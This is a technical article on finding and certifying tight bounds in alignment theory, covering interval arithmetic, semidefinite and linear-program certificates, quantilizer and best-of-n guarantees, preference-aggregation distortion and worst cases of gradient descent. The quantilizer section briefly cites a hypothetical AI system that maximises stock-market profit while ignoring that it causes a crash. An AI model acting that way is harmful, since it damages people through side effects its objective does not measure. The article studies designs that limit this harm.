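# Computer-assisted search for tight bounds in theoretical alignment research

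## What it takes to find, test and certify a tight bound

A mathematical bound states that one quantity never exceeds another, or a fixed multiple of it. The bound is tight if no smaller multiple would do, because some case attains it or comes arbitrarily close. Theoretical alignment research, which uses mathematics to study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, often produces results of this form. A theorem may state that one error is at most a constant times another, or that a policy can do at most a certain amount of harm. Researchers use computers to guess the constant, to look for the case in which the inequality comes closest to failing (worst-case search), and to prove that no case does worse. A proof justifies much more confidence in a bound than an unsuccessful search for a counterexample does, even though neither turns up a violation.

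### The best constant as a maximum

Suppose the claim is that A(x) ≤ C·B(x) for every allowed case x, where A and B are never negative. Dividing by B shows that the best constant C is the largest value of A(x)/B(x) over all cases with B(x) > 0, so finding it is a maximization problem. Cases with B(x) = 0 need a separate check, because there the inequality holds only if A(x) is also 0.

In alignment theory and information theory, A and B often measure information. The entropy of a random variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), the average surprise at learning its value. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. It is zero only when the two are equal, and infinite when Q gives zero probability to an outcome that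 has positive probability under P. It is not symmetric. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads, D(P‖Q) is 0.208 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.189 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures how much information two variables share once a third is known: I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(X,Y|Z), where H(X|Z) is the average entropy left in X given Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, and it can exceed the unconditional mutual information. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) is 0, but I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit because each flip determines the other once Z is known. A natural latent is a variable that makes two observables nearly independent once it is known, and that an observer can nearly recover from either one. The theory of natural latents uses conditional mutual information to measure the errors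 in these approximations.

Sometimes the ratio approaches an upper limit but never reaches it. Pinsker's inequality is a standard example. It states that the squared distance between two distributions is at most half their KL divergence. The distance here is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. For a coin whose chance of heads is 1/2 + ε and a fair coin, the distance is ε and the divergence is 2ε² + (4/3)ε⁴ plus smaller terms. The ratio of squared distance to divergence is about 0.4966 at ε = 0.1 and 0.49997 at ε = 0.01. It approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks but never reaches it, so the inequality would fail with any constant below 1/2.

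### A grid that misses the maximum

The coin with ε = 0.1 proves that Pinsker's constant is at least 0.4966. An explicit case like this is called a witness, and one witness is enough to prove a lower bound on the constant. An upper bound must hold for every pair of distributions, so examples alone can't prove it. That takes a certificate, which is data that a simple exact check turns into a proof for all pairs.

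The smallest useful illustration is the function x(1−x) for x between 0 and 1. The point x = 1/2 gives 1/4, so the maximum is at least 1/4. In the other direction there is the identity

1/4 − x(1−x) = (x − 1/2)².

Since 1/4 − x(1−x) = (x − 1/2)² and a square is never negative, x(1−x) never exceeds 1/4. The identity is a complete certificate of this bound. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the right-hand side, without knowing how it was found.

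Now add a narrow spike:

f(x) = x(1−x) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 − 1000|x − 0.905|).

The extra term is zero except within 0.001 of x = 0.905, where it rises to a peak of 0.3. A program that evaluates f at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 misses the spike, since the nearest grid points are 0.90 and 0.91. The largest of the 101 values is still 0.25, at x = 1/2, but the true maximum, at the tip of the spike, is 0.905 × 0.095 + 0.3 = 0.385975. No one could detect the spike from these values, because x(1−x) alone would give the same ones.

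The grid values give an upper bound on f when combined with a limit on how fast f changes between grid points. The sides of the spike have a slope of 300 and the slope of x(1−x) is at most 1 in size, so f changes by at most 301 per unit of x. No x lies more than 0.005 from a grid point, so f is nowhere above 0.25 + 301 × 0.005 = 1.755. This bound is valid but about four and a half times the true maximum. Reducing the allowance for the gaps between grid points from 1.505 to 0.01 would take about 15,000 grid points, and the same spacing in ten variables would take more than 10⁴¹. For entropy, no finite slope bound holds all the way to p = 0, because the curve −p log p becomes infinitely steep there.

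A common alternative to the grid is hill-climbing, which starts at some point and moves uphill until no small step increases the value. It stops at a local optimum, a point with a higher value than all nearby points. The function f has two local optima, one at 1/2 with value 0.25 and one at the tip of the spike, and only the second is global. If hill-climbing stops at 1/2, its result doesn't show that a higher point exists.

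This difficulty is general. *Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996) shows that a deterministic algorithm without global information can find the global optimum value only if its sample points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. Random moves do not remove the limitation, since for some functions the probability of success is arbitrarily small. Neumaier writes in *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods* that heuristic methods using only function values "can never be sure of not having missed the global optimizer".

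### Upper bounds that cover every case

The formula for f is global information, and interval arithmetic is one way to use it. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so that the true value always lies within the result. If x is between 0.90 and 0.91, then 1−x lies between 0.09 and 0.10, the product x(1−x) lies between 0.081 and 0.091, and the spike term lies between 0 and 0.3. So f is at most 0.391 on that stretch. On each of the other 99 stretches between neighbouring grid points, the spike term is exactly zero and f is at most 0.255. The upper bound across all hundred stretches is therefore 0.391, compared with 1.755 from the slope argument.

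The same ranges also narrow a search. Before the spike is found, the best known value is 0.25, and the program can discard the 85 of the 100 stretches whose upper limits are below it. Fourteen of the remaining fifteen surround x = 1/2, and the other runs from 0.90 to 0.91. Evaluating f at the midpoint of that last stretch, which happens to be the tip of the spike, gives 0.385975 and eliminates the other fourteen. Zhang, Shan and Cagan (2025), in *GPU-based complete search for nonlinear minimization subject to bounds*, run this sort of elimination on graphics processors. The method needs much more computation when there are many variables, because each one increases the number of boxes.

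Relaxation instead replaces the problem with an easier one that allows every original case and some extra ones. The maximum can then only stay the same or go up, so the maximum of the easier problem is a valid upper bound for the original. For example, maximising x(1−x) is the same as maximising x − y subject to y = x², which allows only the points on a curve. Relaxing the condition to y ≥ x² also allows every point above the curve. The resulting region is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

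The relaxed condition holds exactly when the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, y) has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over such matrices in which every local optimum is global. Here the relaxed maximum is still 1/4. In general it may be larger than the original maximum, and the bound is then correct but not tight. Optimisation researchers use SDPs to compute an algorithm's worst case over a class of functions, a task they call the performance estimation problem.

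Solvers for such problems usually return dual multipliers along with the answer, which are nonnegative weights that combine the constraints into a proof of the bound. For example, suppose we want to maximize x + y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. Adding the two constraints, each with weight 1/3, gives x + y ≤ 3. The point x = 2, y = 1 satisfies both constraints and attains 3, so the bound is tight. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in one line in *Convex Optimization* that valid multipliers always give a bound, even if the original problem is not convex. Any allowed point and any valid set of multipliers therefore give an interval that contains the optimum, which *Lagrange Duality* notes provides a non-heuristic stopping criterion for algorithms.

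For an SDP, the weights form a matrix or, in simple cases, a vector. Multiplying a matrix with no negative eigenvalues by the same vector on both sides always gives a nonnegative number. For the matrix above and the vector (1/2, −1), that number is 1/4 − x + y. Substituting y = x² gives (x − 1/2)², the certificate from before. A solver can therefore find by routine calculation an identity that a person would have had to spot.

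### Rounding errors and proof checkers

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about sixteen significant digits. Near a tight bound, the two sides of the inequality are almost equal, so rounding error can make a true inequality look false. In the Pinsker's inequality example again, with ε = 10⁻⁸, the squared distance is 10⁻¹⁶ and the divergence is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the true ratio is just under 1/2. A program may compute the divergence as ln 2 minus the entropy of the biased coin. Both numbers are near 0.693, where floating-point numbers are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the computed difference is a whole multiple of that spacing. A difference of two steps gives a ratio of 0.45, but a difference of one step gives 0.90, which appears to violate the inequality.

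Verified numerics, computation that accounts for every rounding error, removes this ambiguity. The simplest kind uses exact fractions. For example, at x = 181/200 the spike function equals exactly 15439/40000, which is greater than 10000/40000. A researcher can also replace the solver's decimal values for dual multipliers with nearby fractions, then check that these still combine into a valid inequality, perhaps with a slightly worse constant. Logarithms rarely have exact fractional values, so researchers use interval arithmetic for them, rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. A solver that searches exhaustively does not necessarily use any of these methods. Kearfott warns in *Interval Computations, Rigor and Non-Rigor in Deterministic Continuous Global Optimization* that not all popular commercial packages rigorously account for roundoff.

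Proof assistants such as Lean extend the checking to the whole argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People still need to check, mainly, that the formal statement means what they think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets the variables be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it has no valid proof. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous than false ones, because they may have valid proofs. For example, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets division by zero equal to zero, so a bound written as A/B ≤ C holds automatically wherever B = 0, even if A is positive there and A ≤ C·B fails.

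With that precaution, the method works even for very long proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's expert-vetted statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

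### What a failed search is worth

Often a researcher has no certificate, only a search that found no counterexample. How strongly this supports the claim depends on p, the probability that the search would find a counterexample if one existed. If someone checks every candidate exactly, the search always fails when the claim is true and fails with probability 1 − p when the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, a failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − p). Computing time and the number of cases tried matter only through their effect on p. Starting from even odds, a failed search raises the probability that the claim is true to about 56% if p = 0.2 and to about 95% if p = 0.95.

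Only points within about 0.00045 of x = 0.905 refute the false claim that f never exceeds 1/4. A search that evaluates f at random points needs about 250 of them for p = 0.2 and about 3,300 for p = 0.95. The grid of spacing 0.01 has p = 0 however many times it is run. Hill-climbing in very small steps needs only 30 random starts for p = 0.95, because f slopes up towards the tip of the spike all the way from x = 1. Törn, in *Global Optimization*, states that at least one starting point must lie in the optimum's region of attraction, the set of starts from which the climb ends there. With steps longer than the width of the spike, most of those climbs would jump over it.

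In real problems nobody can calculate p this way, because they would need to know where the counterexample is. But a researcher can estimate it by running the same search on problems whose maximum is already known, for instance by planting spikes at random places and counting how many the search finds. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, describes the same procedure for statistical algorithms, whose users hide a structure in artificial data and check whether the algorithm detects it. Finding 19 of 20 planted spikes suggests p = 0.95, but is also compatible with p = 0.75, which would multiply the odds by 4 instead of 20. If the planted spikes are easier to find than a real counterexample would be, the estimate is too high, and nobody can tell from the tests by how much.

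Philosophers of mathematics have debated a related question, whether checking individual numbers supports a claim about all of them. In 2007 Alan Baker held that it gives no support, because every number anyone can check is small, so the sample is biased. Franklin replied that a biased sample weakens an inductive argument without making it worthless. Baker has since argued, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, that the bias can help. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a supposed limit on human strength, that supports the limit more than 1,000 people picked at random would, because athletes are more likely to exceed it. Small numbers are similar because they include an unusually large share of boundary cases and odd combinations of properties. This is in effect an argument about p, and it favours worst-case search over random sampling, because worst-case search deliberately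 looks for cases where the ratio is large.

Baker's leading example shows how far such evidence can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. He had checked this up to 1,500, but it first fails at 906,150,257. Baker maintains that Pólya was still justified in looking for a proof. That seems right, because a search that would severely test most conjectures can still miss the counterexample to this one. Franklin similarly concedes that a reason against a generalisation may apply only to huge numbers. By 2004 calculations had found 10¹³ zeros of the Riemann zeta function where the Riemann hypothesis predicts, but Franklin attributes mathematicians' near-certainty about the hypothesis to its links with other results rather than to the number of zeros found.

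Testing an inequality about probability distributions only on variables with few possible values is like testing a claim about numbers only on small ones. A search over binary variables, however thorough, has no chance (p = 0) of finding a counterexample that needs a variable with at least three values.

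## Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and preference voting: worst cases that can be solved exactly

When a worst-case problem is linear, a computer can solve it without the risk of stopping at a local optimum that isn't global. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The allowed cases form a convex region with flat sides, and if there is a maximum, at least one corner of the region attains it. A solver can move between neighbouring corners until it reaches one with no better neighbour, which is a global maximum. Some bounds in alignment theory come from linear programs small enough to solve by hand.

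### The quantilizer bound

An AI system that always picks the action with the highest score may cause harm that the score doesn't measure. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer design. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

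Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost. The designer does not know c, but assumes that it is never negative and that its mean under the trusted distribution is at most 1. The worst case is then a linear program whose unknowns are the costs:

maximise Σ Q(a)c(a), subject to Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ 1 and c(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

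Sampling from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ 1/q. The factor 1/q is the dual multiplier on the cost constraint. A cost of 1/q on every action in the top fraction and 0 on all others attains the bound, because its mean under the trusted distribution is q × 1/q = 1 and the quantilizer always incurs a cost of 1/q.

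Suppose q = 0.1 and there are 100 equally likely actions. The quantilizer chooses each of the top ten with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. If those ten each have a cost of 10 and the other ninety have a cost of 0, the mean cost is 1 under the trusted distribution and 10 under the quantilizer. Putting a cost of 100 on the top action alone gives the same two means, but a maximiser would incur a cost of 100. With a million equally likely actions and the same mean of 1 under the trusted distribution, the maximiser's cost could reach a million, while the quantilizer's mean cost would still be at most 10.

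The worst-case cost is the maximum of the linear program, which equals the largest value of Q(a)/p(a). It can be below 1/q if the trusted distribution makes single actions very likely. For example, if one action scores highest and has a trusted probability of 0.25, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always chooses it, and the worst-case cost is 4 instead of 10. When several actions tie at the threshold, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability among them in proportion to the trusted distribution.

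The linear program also shows why a designer would choose a quantilizer over other policies with the same guarantee. If a policy chose some action a with probability above p(a)/q, a cost of 1/p(a) on that action alone would push the policy's expected cost above 1/q. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of each action at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within those limits because it gives the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability first.

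The guarantee depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Without it, the top ten actions could each have a cost of K and the other ninety a cost of −K/9. The mean cost under the trusted distribution would then be 0, while the quantilizer's expected cost would be K. Because K could be arbitrarily large, the linear program would have no maximum.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves a model

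Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model, called the reference model, and returns the one that a reward function scores highest. It can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so the probability of returning any given answer is at most n times its probability under the reference model. Best-of-n therefore has the same worst-case cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

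Researchers usually measure how much best-of-n sampling changes a model by the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference model, because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept its abilities. Many of them took this divergence to be exactly log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites six papers that use the formula and proves that it is only an upper bound.

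The formula is right for a model that never gives the same answer twice. An answer's rank u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. A random answer's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

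In a real model, each answer covers an interval of ranks whose length equals the answer's probability. Going from ranks to answers merges outcomes, and merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. The true divergence is therefore at most log n − (n−1)/n.

The smallest example has two equally likely answers, one of them better. With n = 2, best-of-n returns the worse answer only if both draws produce it, which has probability 1/4. The divergence is (3/4) log(3/2) + (1/4) log(1/2), or about 0.131 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the formula gives 0.193. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time, and the divergence rises towards a limit of log 2 ≈ 0.693, while the formula's value grows without limit.

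| n | True divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | Estimator of Beirami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 | 0.693 |

The formula's possible error depends on how likely repeated answers are. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For δ = one in a million, this bound is 0.00018 at n = 10 but 2.0 at n = 1,000, where the formula gives only 5.9. Earlier derivations relied on repeats being unlikely without saying so. Tests on long answers, which usually have tiny probabilities, would have matched the formula to several decimal places, but a model with two possible answers refutes it. The formula still works as a safety guarantee because any error overstates the change.

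The estimator in the last column corrects for repetition. Let ε be the probability of the top-scoring answer under the reference model, and suppose every other answer has negligible probability. The rank calculation then gives a divergence of

(1−ε)ⁿ [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] log([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

This is a proven upper bound for any model whose top answer has probability ε. In practice nobody knows which answer is the top one, so the estimator uses the probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. Its average is only conjectured to still be an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues have no proof, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of randomly generated experiments. In the two-answer case with n = 10, the estimate is only about 0.001 above the true value. A search for cases that minimize this margin would test the conjecture more severely than random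 examples do.

Later work extended the upper bound to models with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models, and showed that best-of-n gets close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. Beirami and colleagues also bound how often best-of-n beats a single answer from the reference model, at n/(n+1). For n = 10, this bound is 91% and the divergence is at most 1.40 nats.

### The distortion of preference-based alignment

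The reward function usually comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward function to everyone's choices and trains the model to score well on it, with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model. But people disagree, and a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much this can reduce average utility.

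In the model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. A user who compares x and y picks x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The larger β is, the more reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy always achieves at least half of the highest average utility an allowed policy could reach.

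Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below D = (β/2)(1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ) if each user makes one comparison, and that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves D exactly. NLHF chooses a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. If users prefer the worst possible answer to the best possible one 1% of the time, β is log 99 ≈ 4.60 and D is 2.34.

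The proof of the upper bound bounds the curve σ with straight lines. For a utility difference d between 0 and 1, σ(βd) − 1/2 lies below its tangent, βd/4, and above the chord sd, where s = σ(β) − 1/2. So the share of users who prefer x to y, minus 1/2, is at most (β/4)U(x) − sU(y), where U is the average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so (β/4)U(NLHF) − sU(best) is at least 0. The ratio U(best)/U(NLHF) is therefore at most β/(4s), which equals D.

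To show that nothing smaller is possible, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which comparisons carry no information. With β = 4.60, suppose that 2.29% of users give answer *a* a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 97.71% give *a* 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority picks *a* over another answer 99% of the time and the majority does so 48.85% of the time, for a weighted average of 50%. Every comparison is a fair coin flip, but the average utility is 0.0229 for *a* and 0.0098 for any other answer, a ratio of 2.344.

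The data would look the same if any other answer replaced *a*. With m answers, every method gives some answer a probability of at most 1/m, and in the worst case that answer is *a*. For m = 100, this forces a distortion of at least 2.29. With more answers and a majority utility below 0.01, the forced distortion can be made arbitrarily close to D. The upper and lower bounds therefore meet, although no single population attains D. If each user makes several comparisons, correlations between a user's choices might reveal which answer is *a*. The lower bound then applies only to methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to all the others, which include RLHF and NLHF.

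| Method | No KL limit | No KL limit, β = 4.60 | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D | at least 2.34 | at least D |
| NLHF | exactly D | 2.34 | exactly D |
| RLHF | at least about β for large β; at most the smaller of D² and 2D | between 3.15 and 4.69 | at least exponential in β |

The RLHF row also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward function. Without a KL limit, both methods choose the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which voting theorists call the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues used the straight-line argument twice to bound this rule's distortion by D², or 5.50 at β = 4.60. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves a bound of 2D, which is lower than D² once β exceeds about 3.8 and nearly matches the lower bound for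 large β.

With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β = 10 and there are three kinds of answer, *a*, *b* and *c*. A minority of 0.045% of users assign a utility of 1 to *b* and 0 to the others. The remaining users assign 1 to *c*, 0.1 to *a* and 0 to *b*. On average, *a* is about 220 times as good as *b*. But if nearly all comparisons involve *c*, the fitted rewards depend mostly on how often each answer beats *c*, which is 0.050% of the time for *b* and 0.035% for *a*. RLHF therefore gives *b* a higher reward than *a*. If the reference model almost never produces *c*, the KL limit rules *c* out, and RLHF picks *b*. NLHF avoids this mistake because it compares policies only with others inside the limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that NLHF's guarantee also holds when developers penalise KL divergence instead of capping it.

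A policy that is good on average may still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that achieves the factor D for every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They apply the straight-line argument to each group separately, and the coin-flip population again shows that no smaller factor is possible in general. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. Distortion in real populations can be much lower than the worst case. In their experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

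### Computing the worst election

Gölz and colleagues built their worst-case populations by algebra, as did Alipour and Goyal. Alipour and Goyal did write the worst case of one voting rule as an optimisation problem, but the problem is not convex, and they bounded it with straight lines instead of running a solver. Computers have contributed more to the older version of the voting problem, where voters rank the candidates without noise.

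Suppose two voters rank two candidates in opposite orders, and a coin flip decides the winner. Each voter has one unit of utility to divide between the candidates, with at least half going to the favourite. In the worst case, one voter gives everything to the favourite and the other splits evenly. One candidate then has a total of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The coin flip yields 1 on average, so the distortion is 1.5/1 = 1.5.

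*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is always a worst case in which each voter divides one unit of utility equally among their top r candidates, for some r, and gives the rest nothing. To test whether the distortion exceeds d, they maximise the best candidate's total utility minus d times the winner's average total utility. This expression is linear in the utilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and the corners are the equal splits. The expression is also a sum over voters, so a program can find each voter's worst split separately. With n voters and m candidates, a linear program with on the order of nm variables can then find the best possible lottery over winners. The previous linear program needed on the order of nm² variables.

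Finding the worst election for a given voting rule is harder because the rankings are also unknown. The problem then involves products of unknowns and is no longer convex. Ebadian and colleagues still compute exact values for up to five candidates under rules that choose a winner with probability proportional to points. These values are much lower than the general bounds suggested, and they change which rule looks best. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) applies linear programs to a setting closer to RLHF, in which utilities are linear functions of an answer's features. Adding near-duplicate answers does not weaken such bounds, because they depend on the number of features, not the number of answers.

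In a variant called metric distortion, voters and candidates are points in a space, and outcomes are judged by the voters' distances to the winner. For given rankings, *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (2019) finds the worst distances with a linear program whose constraints include the triangle inequality. Distortion is a ratio of distances, so rescaling all of them leaves it unchanged, and the paper uses this to keep the ratio out of the program. Researchers conjectured that the best possible metric distortion for rules that may choose at random was 2, but a lower bound of 2.112 refuted this, as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) recounts.

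Two papers from 2026 used computer search to study metric distortion. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, AI tools did much of the work of designing the procedures that search for lower bounds and certify upper bounds. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a computer search behind an upper bound of 2.13713 for a family of randomised rules. The model then determined the best distortion within that family, about 2.12466, through a long case analysis, and wrote a Lean proof of the value to within 10⁻⁵. No randomised rule can achieve a distortion below 2.112, so the best rule in this family is within 0.6% of the optimum.

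## The worst case of gradient descent as a semidefinite program

The linear programs for quantilizers and voting rules had finitely many unknowns, such as the cost of each action. In the search for an optimisation algorithm's worst case, the unknown is a whole function, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, named this search the performance estimation problem (PEP) and used semidefinite programs (SDPs) to bound the worst case. For many standard algorithms, the SDP gives the exact worst case.

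### The textbook bound for gradient descent

Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function f. At each step it computes the gradient g, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves from x to x − (h/L)g. The user fixes the number h in advance.

The standard analysis assumes that f is convex, which means that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. It also assumes that f is L-smooth, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Finally, it assumes that the starting point x₀ lies within distance R of a minimiser. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so these guarantees do not carry over directly to training neural networks.

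The error after N steps is the value of f at the last point minus its minimum. For h = 1, the textbook bound is LR²/(2N). For a single step this is LR²/2, which is no better than the bound that smoothness already gives at x₀. Drori and Teboulle proved that the error is at most LR²/(4N + 2), or LR²/6 for a single step, and that no smaller bound holds.

Rescaling distances and function values turns any case into one with L = R = 1, so the rest of the calculation uses those values.

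### Replacing the function with three points

In one step of gradient descent, the gradient of f at x₀ determines the next point x₁, and the error is f(x₁) minus the minimum of f. Two functions with the same values and gradients at x₀, x₁ and the minimiser therefore produce the same step and the same error. So we can replace f with a short list of positions, values and gradients. The gradient at the minimiser is 0, and we can shift f so that the minimiser and the minimum value are also 0.

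Not every list comes from a smooth convex function. Interpolation conditions are inequalities that hold exactly when some function in the class fits the list. For smooth convex functions with L = 1, the condition is

fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ + ½|gᵢ − gⱼ|²

for every ordered pair of points on the list. Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the value and gradient at xᵢ, ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their coordinates), and |a|² = ⟨a, a⟩.

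Every smooth convex function f satisfies this condition. Subtracting the tangent at xⱼ from f leaves a smooth convex function whose minimum is 0, at xⱼ, and whose gradient at xᵢ is gᵢ − gⱼ. A gradient step from xᵢ lowers a function with L = 1 by at least half the squared length of its gradient there. Since the difference cannot fall below 0, it must be at least ½|gᵢ − gⱼ|² at xᵢ, which is the condition.

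In *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015) proved the converse by constructing a function to fit any list that satisfies the inequalities. At each point on the list, they place a quadratic bowl of curvature 1 that has the required value and gradient there. The largest convex function that lies below all the bowls fits the list. Drori and Teboulle had used the same inequalities three years earlier, but only as properties that every such function has. Without the converse, their SDP was a relaxation that might have allowed lists no function fits.

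More obvious conditions allow lists that no function in the class matches. The definitions of convexity and smoothness suggest requiring fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ and |gᵢ − gⱼ| ≤ |xᵢ − xⱼ| for every pair. These two conditions describe the class exactly when imposed at all points of space, but they are too weak when imposed only at the listed points. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable with value 1 and slope −2 at x = −1, and value 0 and slope −1 at x = 0. Both conditions hold, but no differentiable convex function has these values and slopes. A convex function never goes below its tangent at 0, and that tangent has height 1 at x = −1, so the function would touch it there. A differentiable function can touch the tangent from above only if its slope at that point is −1, but the listed slope is −2.

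In a performance estimation problem, the gap can be large. Let x₀ = (1, 0), with gradient (0.6, 0.8) and value 0.6. A step with h = 1 gives x₁ = (0.4, −0.8), and suppose the gradient there is (0.6, −0.2) and the value 0.4. The two weak conditions hold for every pair of points, including pairs with the minimiser at 0. A solver that used only those conditions would report a worst-case error of at least 0.4, although the true figure is 1/6. The exact condition rules this list out because it requires f₀, which is 0.6 here, to be at least 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1.

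### From vectors to inner products

The list turns an infinite problem into a finite one, but the finite problem isn't convex, because the conditions contain products of unknown vectors. Hill-climbing can therefore stop at a function that isn't the worst case. For example, with h = 1.4 and functions of one variable, a step from 1 on f(x) = x²/2 leads to −0.4, where the error is 0.08. On any slightly different function, the step also overshoots the minimiser. But an overshooting step always lands within 0.4 of the minimiser, where smoothness limits the error to 0.4²/2 = 0.08, so x²/2 is a local maximum. The true maximum is about 0.132, reached by a function with a gentle constant slope, on which the step falls well short of the minimiser.

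Treating the inner products as the unknowns solves this problem. For one step with h = 1, x₁ = x₀ − g₀, so every position and gradient is a linear combination of x₀, g₀ and g₁. The inner products of these three vectors form a symmetric 3×3 matrix, called the Gram matrix. Its six distinct entries and the values f₀ and f₁ make eight unknowns. The interpolation conditions and the limit on the starting distance, |x₀|² ≤ 1, are all linear in these unknowns.

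A Gram matrix never has negative eigenvalues. Conversely, any symmetric 3×3 matrix without negative eigenvalues is the Gram matrix of some three vectors in three-dimensional space, and a standard matrix factorisation recovers them. The worst case of one step is therefore the optimal value of an SDP that maximises f₁ subject to six interpolation conditions, the distance limit and the eigenvalue condition.

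As in any SDP, every local maximum is a global maximum. From any allowed point that is not a global maximum, the straight line to one stays inside the allowed set, and f₁ rises steadily along it. With h = 1.4, for example, the point halfway between the two solutions above has an error of about 0.106. It corresponds to a function of two variables, so a search limited to functions of one variable could not find it.

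For N steps, the Gram matrix has N + 2 rows, and there are (N + 1)(N + 2) interpolation conditions. Neither number depends on the dimension of the space.

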